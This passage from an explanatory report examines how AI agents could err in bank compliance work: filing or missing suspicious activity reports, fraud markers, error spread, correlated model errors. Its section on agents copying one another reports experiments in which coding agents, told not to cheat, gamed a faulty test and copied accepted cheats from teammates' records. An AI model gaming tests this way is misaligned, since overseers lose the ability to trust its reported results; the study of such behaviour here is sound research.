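| Suspicious activity report | Transactions of $5,000 or more that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve crime, evade reporting rules or lack a lawful purpose | 30 days after detecting the facts, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | Compliance staff, who decide whether to file; the report names a contact at the bank |
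| Periodic return, such as the quarterly call report | The end of the period | Usually 30 days after the quarter ends | The chief financial officer signs and directors attest |

The threshold rule is easy to misapply. In the United States, a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, although neither deposit would do so alone. A deposit of exactly 10,000 triggers a report in Australia, where the threshold is A$10,000 or more, but not in the United States, where the total must exceed $10,000.

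Agents had trouble finishing this kind of work in the simulated bank. When they had to add up a customer's cash deposits and refer them for review, Rupawalla found that Gemini passed seven of eight attempts, Opus five, and Grok and Sol only one each. Part of Grok's difficulty was with briefing the customer. It correctly kept the review confidential, but in seven attempts it failed to complete the briefing that the rules still allowed.

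If an agent puts a group of overdue loans in the wrong category in a periodic return, the return misstates the bank's financial health, though the totals may still balance. Errors in periodic returns involve no accusation against anyone.

### From alert to filing

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,600 in cash on three Fridays in a row. A monitoring rule raises an alert for structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to avoid the reports banks file above a set threshold. Structuring is a crime in the United States even if the money was earned legally.

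An investigator or an agent then gathers the evidence, including earlier deposits and whatever the owner has told the bank about the business. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that deposits close to $10,000 aren't enough to require a report. A report is required only if the bank knows of unlawful activity, suspects it or has reason to suspect it.

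One ground for suspicion is that a transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank, after examining the available facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. A careful search therefore protects the customer. For example, a café's deposits may look unusual, but the branch may have a note from spring in which the owner mentioned a new market stall on Thursdays. An agent that never opens the note can truthfully write that it found no explanation, and the bank then has grounds to report a café that has done nothing wrong.

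If the suspicion remains, someone writes the narrative, which must explain who did what, when, where and how. The form also requires the customer's identifying details, the dates, the type of activity and a contact at the bank. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages take between 25 and 315 minutes. Compliance staff then approve the report and submit it electronically, and the bank must keep the supporting documents for at least five years.

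If the activity continues, the bank may report it again. Under the timetable in Mondaq's *FinCEN and banking regulators issue new FAQs on suspicious activity reports*, a bank that files its first report on day 30 reviews the next 90 days, which end on day 120, and files the follow-up by day 150. Banks can instead report each new instance under the normal deadlines.

### Reports that never leave the bank

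In May 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced "intelligent deposit machines", which automatically count cash and credit it to an account. Customers could anonymously deposit up to A$20,000 at a time, according to Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law*. The bank had to send a threshold report for each cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that collects financial intelligence and enforces money-laundering law.

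The machines produced the right reports at first. According to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA update on AUSTRAC matter* (2017), the bank installed an unrelated software update in late 2012, and a coding error stopped the machines from creating the reports. The bank said the error became apparent in 2015, and the machines have reported correctly since September of that year. AUSTRAC alleged that by then the bank had failed to send 53,506 reports on time, or roughly 50 a day for almost three years.

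AUSTRAC took the bank to court in 2017. It also alleged that the bank had not assessed the machines' money-laundering risk until three years after introducing them, and had failed to monitor 778,370 accounts as its own rules required. The two sides settled in June 2018 for A$700 million, which AUSTRAC said would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history. The bank had expected to pay far less, and had set aside A$375 million in its previous half-year accounts (Commonwealth Bank, 2018).

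Only part of the penalty was for the late threshold reports. Bright Law's *AUSTRAC settles CBA AML/CTF civil penalty action* attributes A$100 million to the unmonitored accounts and A$55 million to failures in reporting suspicious matters, among other items.

Commonwealth Bank admitted that the reports were late but argued that the court should treat them as a single course of conduct when setting the penalty (*CBA response to amended AUSTRAC and shareholder class action*). The argument is partly reasonable, since one coding error caused all of them, but each missing report also deprived the police of a different lead. The same dispute could arise if an agent misread one instruction and applied it 50,000 times.

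Westpac, another large Australian bank, failed to properly report international transfers, which Australian banks must report whatever the amount. According to AUSTRAC, the failure covered more than 19.5 million transfer instructions over nearly five years, and over 72% of all incoming instructions Westpac received between November 2013 and September 2018 came from four foreign banks and were reported late. Random clerical errors would not cluster like that, so whole payment channels were probably missing from the reporting process.

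These foreign banks were correspondent banks, which used Westpac to make payments in Australia. AUSTRAC attributed the failures to Westpac's poor checks of these banks and weak controls over the services it gave them. Westpac appears to have found the problem itself, since AML Intelligence (2020) describes findings that later went to AUSTRAC. The unreported transfers came to more than A$11 billion. The Federal Court of Australia ordered a penalty of A$1.3 billion for these and other failings, and AUSTRAC says Westpac admitted more than 23 million breaches in total.

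No AI agent played a part in either case, but both show how long a bank can go without noticing that reports are missing. Commonwealth Bank's machines still credited the right sums, so customers had nothing to complain about. A failed attempt to send a report usually produces an error message, but these machines never created the reports. An agent instructed to file everything in its queue would have emptied the queue each day and correctly reported that it had finished, while the same reports were still missing.

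A bank can find such a gap by comparing the number of cash transactions over the threshold in its ledger with the number of reports the authority has accepted. It can't do the same for suspicious activity reports, because it has no record of how many it should have filed. If an agent wrongly closes suspicious alerts, the bank will find out only if someone reopens the files or the police arrest a customer.

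Missing reports also deprive investigators of evidence. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began with a report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. Nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. Fewer investigations began with threshold reports, but 66.8% of new investigations had a main subject who appeared in one.

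### Duplicates and wrong details

If the connection drops after an agent submits a report but before the confirmation arrives, the agent can file a duplicate by submitting it again. It can also describe continuing activity in a new initial report instead of linking it to the earlier one. A second threshold report on the same deposit mostly causes clutter, but several suspicious activity reports make a customer look more suspect than one would, even if they all describe the same activity.

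Wrong details can be more serious. Agents in the simulated bank sometimes confused one record's identifier with another's. In a real report, an agent making the same mistake could name the wrong person, such as a father who shares a name and address with his son. Filing software can reject an impossible date or a missing postcode, but it will accept a valid tax number that belongs to somebody else.

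An error of this kind can also make an otherwise correct report hard to find. If the report gives the café owner's name correctly but the wrong account number, an investigator who searches for the real account number won't find it.

### Invented and omitted facts

Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and asked them to write suspicious activity narratives. The drafts were coherent in simple cases. In cases with several subjects and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Investigators spent so long checking and correcting the drafts that they saved no time.

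The paper gives no error rate for these drafts. It cites another publication for the claim that language models often invent material in more than 20–30% of what they write. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may do better.

Naik and colleagues built a system in which separate agents look for types of crime, write the report's narrative and check it. Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper converts the efficiency rating to 61% and presents it as the time saved, but nobody timed the work. The rating shows only that the investigators found the drafts moderately helpful.

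Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, measured errors more directly, though in written reasons for handling an alert, not in finished reports. They used synthetic data to compare three set-ups. In the first, the model received only the alert and some transactions. In the second, it also received relevant policies, customer details and past cases, and had to cite them. The third, the full system, added counterfactual checks, which change or remove a fact and rerun the case to see whether the conclusion changes as it should.

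| Error | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of evidence that the model never received | 38% | 4% | 2% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence doesn't support | 46% | 17% | 12% |
| Wrong amounts, thresholds or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right documents. Even with every check in place, 12% of sentences lacked support, which would mean two or three in a 20-sentence narrative.

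*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on real alerts at the Singaporean bank OCBC. A scoring model looks for mule accounts using 280 inputs. A standard method estimates how much each input raised or lowered the score, and a language model turns the ten most influential inputs into a note for analysts. Evaluators used a scale of 1 to 5 to score three language models' notes on 20 alerts, without knowing which model had written each note.

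| Model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 3.65 | 3.30 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 | 40.4 |

All three models exaggerated how much some inputs affected the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. They also misread ratios of money coming in to money going out. OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest of the three, though Qwen left out less information.

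These notes help analysts decide what to investigate, and OCBC doesn't file them. But the evaluators scored them partly on whether analysts could copy the text into their own write-ups without rewording it, so a mistake could easily reach a report. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test can't show whether a model would write an equally damning note about an innocent customer.

Omissions in a draft report are harder to catch than invented details. A reviewer who doubts a payment can look for it in the account history. But a draft about the café owner could list every deposit correctly and leave out the market stall, and the reviewer would have to reread the original file to notice. Torres and colleagues partly address this by making the model list contradictory and missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its conclusion.

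Ordinary software can make unfounded claims too. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that wrote suspicious activity narratives from a fixed template. When an alert was based on a general indicator instead of particular transactions, the template produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by an empty list. The developers corrected it to state that the indicator alone doesn't identify any conduct to report. Readers would probably have noticed the zero, but a language model might have invented payments to fill the list.

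### Filing to avoid blame

Defensive filing means reporting a customer on weak suspicion because the bank fears punishment for not reporting. US law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, but regulators can fine a bank for failing to file required reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, in cases against TD Bank, the cash-transport company Brink's and a casino.

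Agents could make defensive filing more common by making reports cheaper. Suppose that failing to report a criminal costs a bank $20,000 on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. If p is the probability that a customer's activity is criminal and c is the cost of a report, a bank that considers only its own costs will file whenever

p × $20,000 > c.

If an investigator's work on a report costs $200, the bank files when p is above 1%. If an agent reduces the cost to $2, the threshold falls to 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The law still requires a reason for suspicion, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any customer.

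Better investigation could let a bank escalate far fewer innocent customers while missing slightly more suspicious ones. In tests by Torres and colleagues, fixed rules caught 78% of suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were truly suspicious. The full system caught 75%, and 53% of its escalations were correct. A language model without retrieved evidence caught only 60%, and 31% of its escalations were correct. The tests used synthetic alerts, and real ones may be harder to judge.

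In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million reports of cash transactions above a threshold. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in calendar year 2025, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. The two totals use different bases, so the lower one doesn't show that filings fell. The rise since 2022 doesn't prove defensive filing, because fraud may also have increased.

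Spending ten minutes reading each of the 4.8 million reports would take 800,000 hours a year, the work of about 440 full-time staff. Each 10% increase in reports would require another 44. Investigators mostly search the database for people who already interest them, and FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. Some reports are read systematically. The IRS describes review teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to look for leads.

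Excess reports therefore waste time by lengthening review teams' lists and by adding to search results the names of innocent people, whom investigators then have to rule out. How much time this wastes is uncertain. In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 database users, 91% said the information was valuable, although FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

Davis Polk describes the guidance that FinCEN and the US banking regulators issued in October 2025 as an attempt to reduce the burden of filing. The guidance clarifies the rule on deposits near $10,000 and says that banks don't have to document a decision not to file, which removes one reason to file when in doubt. But if a bank lets an agent close alerts without recording why, nobody can later check whether the agent was right.

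According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*, the guidance also doesn't require a separate manual review of a customer after a bank files a report. The bank may rely on its usual controls, "automated or otherwise", if they are reasonably designed. This doesn't authorize the bank to let an agent decide whom to report. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) points out that FinCEN has given no guidance on using AI outputs in a report's narrative, so banks are unsure whether reasons generated by a model meet the requirements.

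### Correcting a filed report

The rules on amendments let a bank correct a report after filing it, but not fully reverse it. A US bank that finds an error in a suspicious activity report must file a corrected version. It enters the identification number of the earlier report, completes the whole form again, and explains the changes in the narrative. It can use the same procedure to add important new information. Threshold reports have a similar correction process, and banks can resubmit periodic returns.

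A bank can also send missing reports late, as Commonwealth Bank did. In the United States, a bank that discovers a backlog of unfiled threshold reports asks FinCEN whether it needs to submit the old ones. Late reports complete the database, but the police can no longer follow cash that moved three years earlier.

If a report contains a wrong amount or a misspelt name, the bank can file a correction, which an investigator who later searches the database can find. But the form only lets a bank correct or amend an earlier report, not withdraw it. If the bank should never have suspected the customer, the most it can do is file an amendment saying that its suspicion was unfounded, which leaves the customer's name in the system.

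The correction may also come too late. Staff at 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database, and some federal agencies have access through their own systems. Before the bank corrects the report, an investigator may have copied the original into a case file, questioned the customer's business partners or asked other banks for records. The bank may also have closed the customer's account.

Customers can't ask the bank to correct a report they don't know about, whereas they can dispute a mistake they find in their credit file, even if the agency handles the dispute badly. The bank has to find its own error, and it has little reason to look once an agent has marked the case as filed.

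## How one error spreads, and how fast

The longer an agent's error goes unnoticed, the more people it reaches. A simple formula gives the number:

customers wrongly affected = decisions per hour × share wrong × hours until someone stops the process.

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions an hour, gets 5% of them wrong and runs for seven hours before staff stop it. It harms 700 people. A human team making 60 decisions an hour with the same error rate harms 21 in that time. (The figures are illustrative.)

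The team makes mistakes at the same rate as the agent, so it would also harm 700 people over the same 14,000 decisions. It would need about 233 hours, or almost six working weeks, whereas an agent that started at midnight would finish by seven in the morning. The first complaints about the team's decisions would probably arrive within days, when it had made only a small part of its mistakes.

Staff have to notice the error, trace it to the agent and switch the agent off. Noticing the error can take by far the longest, as when Equifax's server sent out wrong credit scores for about three weeks. In the example, halving the error rate would spare 350 people, but stopping the agent after one hour instead of seven would spare 600. A volume cap, which limits how many accounts an agent can block in an hour, reduces the first number in the formula.

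An average error rate of 5% can hide an error that affects everyone in one group. If newly self-employed people make up 5% of applicants and the agent misreads the rule about them, it may refuse all of them and treat everyone else correctly. Deloitte's *AI Architecture in Banking* describes a hypothetical case in which a mortgage agent starts to decline an unusually high share of one customer segment. Nobody notices at first, because the bank monitors only the agent's overall performance.

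The formula also leaves out copies of the errors in downstream systems, which take another system's output as their input. If three downstream systems each copy the agent's 700 errors, staff have 2,800 records to correct instead of 700. At ten minutes a record, repairing seven hours of errors would take about 467 hours. During that time, the copies can lead to new decisions even though the agent is no longer running.

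### One false suspicion inside a bank

Suppose the bank's agent never opens the branch's note about the café owner's new market stall, and records the Friday cash deposits as unexplained.

The suspicion first goes into the customer risk record, which the bank's fraud, credit and compliance systems all read. US rules require a bank to develop a risk profile of each customer, monitor the account, and update customer information when the risk warrants it. A compliance agent that raises the owner's risk rating is therefore applying these rules as intended, but to a false fact. Banks differ in how many of their other systems read the rating.

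Suppose the café owner then applies for a loan. No rule requires a lender to refuse a customer because of a suspicion, but "unexplained cash" in the record gives an agent an obvious reason to do so. The refusal would also be hard to explain, because the bank must give accurate reasons in its adverse action notice but can't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. It can cite the underlying facts, such as income it couldn't verify, if those facts led to the refusal.

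In another of Deloitte's invented cases, an anti-money-laundering agent and a credit agent reach conflicting conclusions about the same customer and take contradictory actions. The café owner might receive a loan offer and an account freeze on the same morning, which would be confusing but would at least alert someone to the problem. If the credit agent instead copies the other agent's suspicion, the bank's records are consistent and the error is harder to see.

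Next, the bank reports the owner to the authorities. The owner keeps depositing the takings from the stall, so the activity continues. Under the US timetable for continuing activity, the bank repeats its mistake in a second report by day 150 and, if nothing changes, in a third by day 270.

Repeated reports can lead a bank to close an account. Under the manual that US bank examiners use, banks should set criteria for closing an account after repeated reports. The manual doesn't specify how many reports, and a bank can keep the customer. But an agent applying a rule such as "refer for closure after three reports" would refer the café owner's account without finding anything new.

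Copies of a suspicion are dangerous partly because they look like confirmation. Suppose that 1% of customers with similar deposits are laundering money, and that a launderer is ten times as likely as an honest customer to attract a suspicion like this one. One suspicion then raises the chance that the owner is a launderer from 1% to about 9%. If an agent finds a high risk rating, a refused loan and an earlier report that all come from the same unopened note, but treats them as three independent pieces of evidence, it would put the chance at 91% rather than 9%.

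To avoid this, an agent needs to know where each entry came from. In Deloitte's account of how such systems fail, that information is often missing. In its example, an agent has marked a customer for extra checks, but several source systems hold conflicting records and the compliance team can't work out which of them prompted the decision.

### Waiting for consent in the United Kingdom

In the UK, a bank's suspicion can also hold up a customer's money while the authorities consider the case. A bank that moves money it suspects comes from crime risks committing an offence. To protect itself, it can send the UK Financial Intelligence Unit a suspicious activity report requesting a defence against a money-laundering charge. Many people still call this defence "consent". The unit is part of the National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with organised crime.

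The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) describes the procedure. The bank must not carry out the transaction for seven full working days, starting on the first working day after the request, unless the unit grants the defence sooner. If the unit doesn't reply in that time, the bank can go ahead. If the unit refuses, the bank must wait a further 31 calendar days, which a court can extend. If a bank makes a request on a Monday and receives a refusal on the last possible day, the customer could therefore wait more than five weeks, even without an extension.

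Most waits are much shorter. The unit took 2.8 days on average in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The delays also help the authorities restrain suspected criminal funds. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that they restrained a record amount that year, mainly as a result of these requests.

An innocent customer can do little while the bank waits for consent. The article *Money laundering* describes a Court of Appeal ruling that courts should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31-day period when a bank has frozen an account and asked for consent. Even a granted request doesn't clear the customer, because the National Crime Agency says its decision is not a statement about whether the money is criminal. An agent that later reads the file should not count the grant for or against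 the customer.

Closing an account can start the same process, since the bank has to return the balance to someone it suspects. If the bank has done its checks on the customer, it doesn't need a defence to close the account and pay out less than £3,000 in suspect money. Since a 2023 law, it can also hold back the suspect sum and let the customer use the rest of the account without requesting a defence. An agent that freezes a £20,000 balance because £500 of it is suspect may therefore go further than UK money-laundering law requires.

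An agent can make several mistakes on the form itself. The bank has to select "yes" when the online form asks whether it wants a defence. If an agent writes the request only in the narrative, the unit won't consider it. The agent might then wait seven working days, take the silence as permission and release the money, which would leave the bank without a defence. If the agent leaves out a required element, the unit can close the case, and the seven days start again when the bank submits a new request. Both mistakes are plausible, because agents in simulated banks often reached the right decision and then failed to complete the required actions.

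One bank's errors could also delay other banks' customers. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* count 57,666 requests in 2024–25, or about 230 per working day. Software can submit reports in bulk. If the agent in the first example raised 700 false suspicions overnight and made a request for each, the unit would receive as many requests as the whole country usually sends in about three working days. It would have seven working days to sort through them, and any criminal money it missed could leave with a valid defence.

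### From one bank to the next

Banks also share suspicions about customers with one another. In the UK, members of the fraud-prevention organisation Cifas can place a marker against a person in its National Fraud Database, which other members check. *A Guide to Cifas Marker Removal* (2022), by the law firm Setfords, explains that a marker typically lasts up to six years and can affect bank accounts, credit, insurance and some jobs. The organisation that files it doesn't have to tell the customer, and many people find out only when a lender refuses them.

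To justify a marker, the bank needs more than a suspicion. It must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted an identified fraud or financial crime, and its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, applies this test when a customer complains.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6164429* shows how quickly a bank can act and how long the customer may wait for a correction. In July 2025 an 18-year-old opened an account with Zopa Bank to sell tickets. The next day he received £140, and the sender disputed the payment almost immediately. Zopa blocked and closed the account within three days of its opening, and filed a Cifas marker without asking for his side.

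He later produced evidence that he had been selling real tickets. An investigator at the ombudsman service first sided with him, then changed their mind after Zopa supplied further fraud reports. The ombudsman finally ordered Zopa to remove the marker and gave him until 14 May 2026, about ten months after the closure, to accept the decision. He received no compensation because he hadn't given enough evidence of how the marker had affected him. The decision doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent with the power to close accounts and file markers could do both in minutes.

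Other customers take years to complain. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276164*, TSB filed a marker in February 2023 and the customer complained in late July 2025. TSB had blocked the incoming money, asked him about it and received no reply.

A customer's silence also counted against him in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5778214*. The Co-operative Bank stopped a suspect payment, asked the customer to explain it, got no reply, filed a marker and closed the account. He said that he had never opened the account or seen the messages. The ombudsman didn't believe him, partly because the bank had sent the card and PIN to his address, and left the marker in place. That conclusion seems reasonable on the evidence, but an agent that treats every missing reply as evidence of fraud would also flag people who had changed their number or lost access to the app when the bank blocked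 them.

Filing a marker late can do extra damage to a young customer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5786086*, a man complained that Barclays had closed his account in March 2024 but waited until August to file the marker. He had turned 21 by then, and he believed this meant the marker would last six years instead of three.

To remove a marker, the customer must first complain to every organisation that filed one. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*, the firm has 15 working days to give a final answer or say that it needs longer, in which case it must answer within 35 days. If the customer is still unhappy, Cifas can conduct its own review, and the ombudsman can examine the firm's conduct. The deadlines run from the complaint, so they can't start until the customer finds out about the marker.

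A bank that discovers a faulty agent could remove all the markers the agent filed without waiting for complaints, but it would need a complete list of them. If staff can't tell those markers from the ones people filed, they may have to review every marker.

In the United States, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services similarly collect reports of account misuse, which banks consult before opening accounts. A bank that wrongly closes the café owner's account for suspected fraud may send such a report, and the next bank the owner applies to may then refuse to open an account. Both companies fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so a customer can ask for their file and dispute an entry. By law, the company generally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 in some circumstances, but a correction may take longer if the bank keeps insisting that its report was right.

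A mistaken freeze can also damage a customer's credit record, even though banks don't send suspicious activity reports to credit bureaux. US lenders report the status of most consumer loans to three bureaux, including Equifax (*Credit Scores*, 2024). If a freeze causes a customer to miss a loan payment, the lender can accurately report the payment as late. The customer's credit score then falls, and other lenders offer worse terms or refuse to lend. Lifting the freeze or deleting the fraud marker doesn't remove the late payment from the record, so the customer has to ask for that separately. *Credit Scores* also finds that existing scores are less accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, so these borrowers are more exposed to a mistake that many lenders share.

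### One fault behind many agents

Agents that depend on the same component can make the same mistake without copying one another. Large banks increasingly let staff build agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the US bank BNY are building agents on its platform, and that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable systems.

A platform saves work by giving each new agent ready-made tools and permissions. Suppose a bank intends its fraud agents only to hold single payments, but the standard permission template also lets them freeze accounts. If staff have built 40 agents from the template, all 40 can freeze accounts from their first day. Hsu and colleagues warn that such a fault would appear in every agent at once, and that assessing each agent separately could miss it. Their warning is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but ordinary permission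 systems work the same way. Correcting the shared template can also fix every agent at once, if the agents don't keep an old copy.

A supplier can spread a fault to many banks. Deloitte describes a hypothetical scenario in which a provider's update changes a model's behaviour in a narrow set of cases, and several lenders get odd results before anyone identifies the cause. Real updates do change decisions. Han found that newer versions of Claude Opus gave more cautious answers, so banks using the same model could all become stricter in the same week.

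Identical rules can have the same effect even when banks share no software. For example, Thai banks that followed the same trails of stolen money suspended about 10,000 accounts in a week.

### When every lender makes the same mistake

A wrongly refused applicant can normally try another lender. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. The chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵) if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if their errors coincide completely. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes the worry that if all banks assessed people in the same way, anyone refused by one bank would be refused by every other.

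Real lenders would fall somewhere in between. The table shows what happens if 100,000 creditworthy people apply to all five lenders, and some share of each lender's errors comes from a cause common to all five while the rest are independent.

| Share of errors with a common cause | People refused by at least one lender | People refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,951 | 1 |
| 10% | 38,529 | 1,001 |
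| 50% | 27,503 | 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The lenders make 50,000 wrongful refusals in every row, whether or not their errors share a cause. When they do, fewer people are refused, but more are shut out completely. Even if a common cause is behind only a tenth of the errors, the number shut out rises from one person to about 1,000.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that all used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the supplier's models recommended for or against each applicant. Forty-two of the models served more than one company. Among people who had applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, significantly more than if the decisions had been independent.

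The gap is clearer among people who applied for four positions: 10% were rejected for all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each position had independently rejected that share, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected for all four, though this comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others. In a simulation, an applicant had to try 25 models to cut the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

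Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies didn't all depend on one supplier, and applicants were rejected everywhere they applied as often as would be expected if each company decided independently. This makes the shared supplier a likely cause of the excess rejections, though the two studies differed in other ways. Some applicants may also have been poor candidates for every job they tried, so the excess isn't a count of mistakes.

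Part of the effect probably comes from shared data. The supplier stored each person's game results and reused them for almost a year, so one poor set of results could count against an applicant many times. Credit files are shared in a similar way, so five lenders with five different models would all see the same wrongly recorded missed payment.

Buying models from different companies only partly protects banks from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more similar when models came from the same company, and also when models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, a bank may find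 it harder to buy one whose mistakes differ from its competitors'.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to the five-lender example, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a lender that should approve an applicant has essentially one, which is to refuse. The example depends instead on how often two models are wrong about the same applicant. Kim and colleagues come closer to this with a simulation in which each firm interviews the top quarter of job applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those 20% may have been rightly rejected, because sensible firms should agree about a hopeless application.

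Shared models may also shut out some groups more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of exclusion, and argue that concerns about people's agency count both for and against it. Kim and colleagues took account of firms competing for workers, and found that applicants who got jobs received, on average, positions they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. That benefit may be smaller in lending. A firm with one vacancy has to hire another applicant if its first choice goes elsewhere, but a lender that loses a customer doesn't have to lend to someone it has refused.

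A shared model can also be more accurate than the models it replaces. If all five lenders adopted one that wrongly refused only 1% of creditworthy applicants, total errors would fall by nine-tenths, from 50,000 to 5,000. But 1,000 people would be refused by all five lenders, compared with one person under the less accurate, independent models. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to be refused everywhere than to be refused once, and it is much worse for someone who needs a bank account to receive wages.

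### When agents copy one another

Agents that work together can also pick up bad methods from one another. Vaid measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. The agents had instructions not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

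In Vaid's experiments, most of which used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Some agents copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated anyway. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The record still showed agents a method that passed the test. A bank might have the same problem if it marks a bad case file as "rejected" but leaves it where other agents can read it.

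The effect partly carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%. Starting each customer's case in a new session might limit the spread, as long as the agent doesn't read a shared file of past cases.

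Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and the record had no labels. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the habit didn't become permanent.

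After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. In a bank, the closest equivalent to acceptance may be a status such as "case closed". If one agent clears fraud alerts with a stock explanation and the case system marks them complete, agents that consult past cases may learn to do the same.

These percentages are not a reliable estimate for a bank. The agents faced a test that they could pass only by cheating, whereas a fraud agent can usually resolve an alert honestly if it has enough time and information. In most of the experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. Results varied widely between models. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. In an earlier study that Vaid cites, the two companies' models showed the opposite pattern,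 and Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments still give a bank reason to test its agents in teams.

Cheating is also different from an honest mistake, such as missing the note about the market stall. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent reads everything that earlier agents wrote. It calculates a value that is below one if the chain reduces factual errors overall and above one if it amplifies them. A longer chain isn't necessarily worse, because a later agent may correct an earlier one.

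*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies how a group of agents comes to agree on a false statement. It defines false consensus as occurring when the share of agents that have adopted the statement passes a set level and stays there for several rounds. In the café owner's case, the fraud, credit and reporting agents might all keep repeating that the cash has no explanation, so a person who asked any of them for a second opinion would get the same answer.

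Some of this spread may be predictable. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of multi-agent system. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the outcomes, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The tests used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so a bank would have to repeat the measurements with its own agents and cases.

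### Measured and asserted speeds

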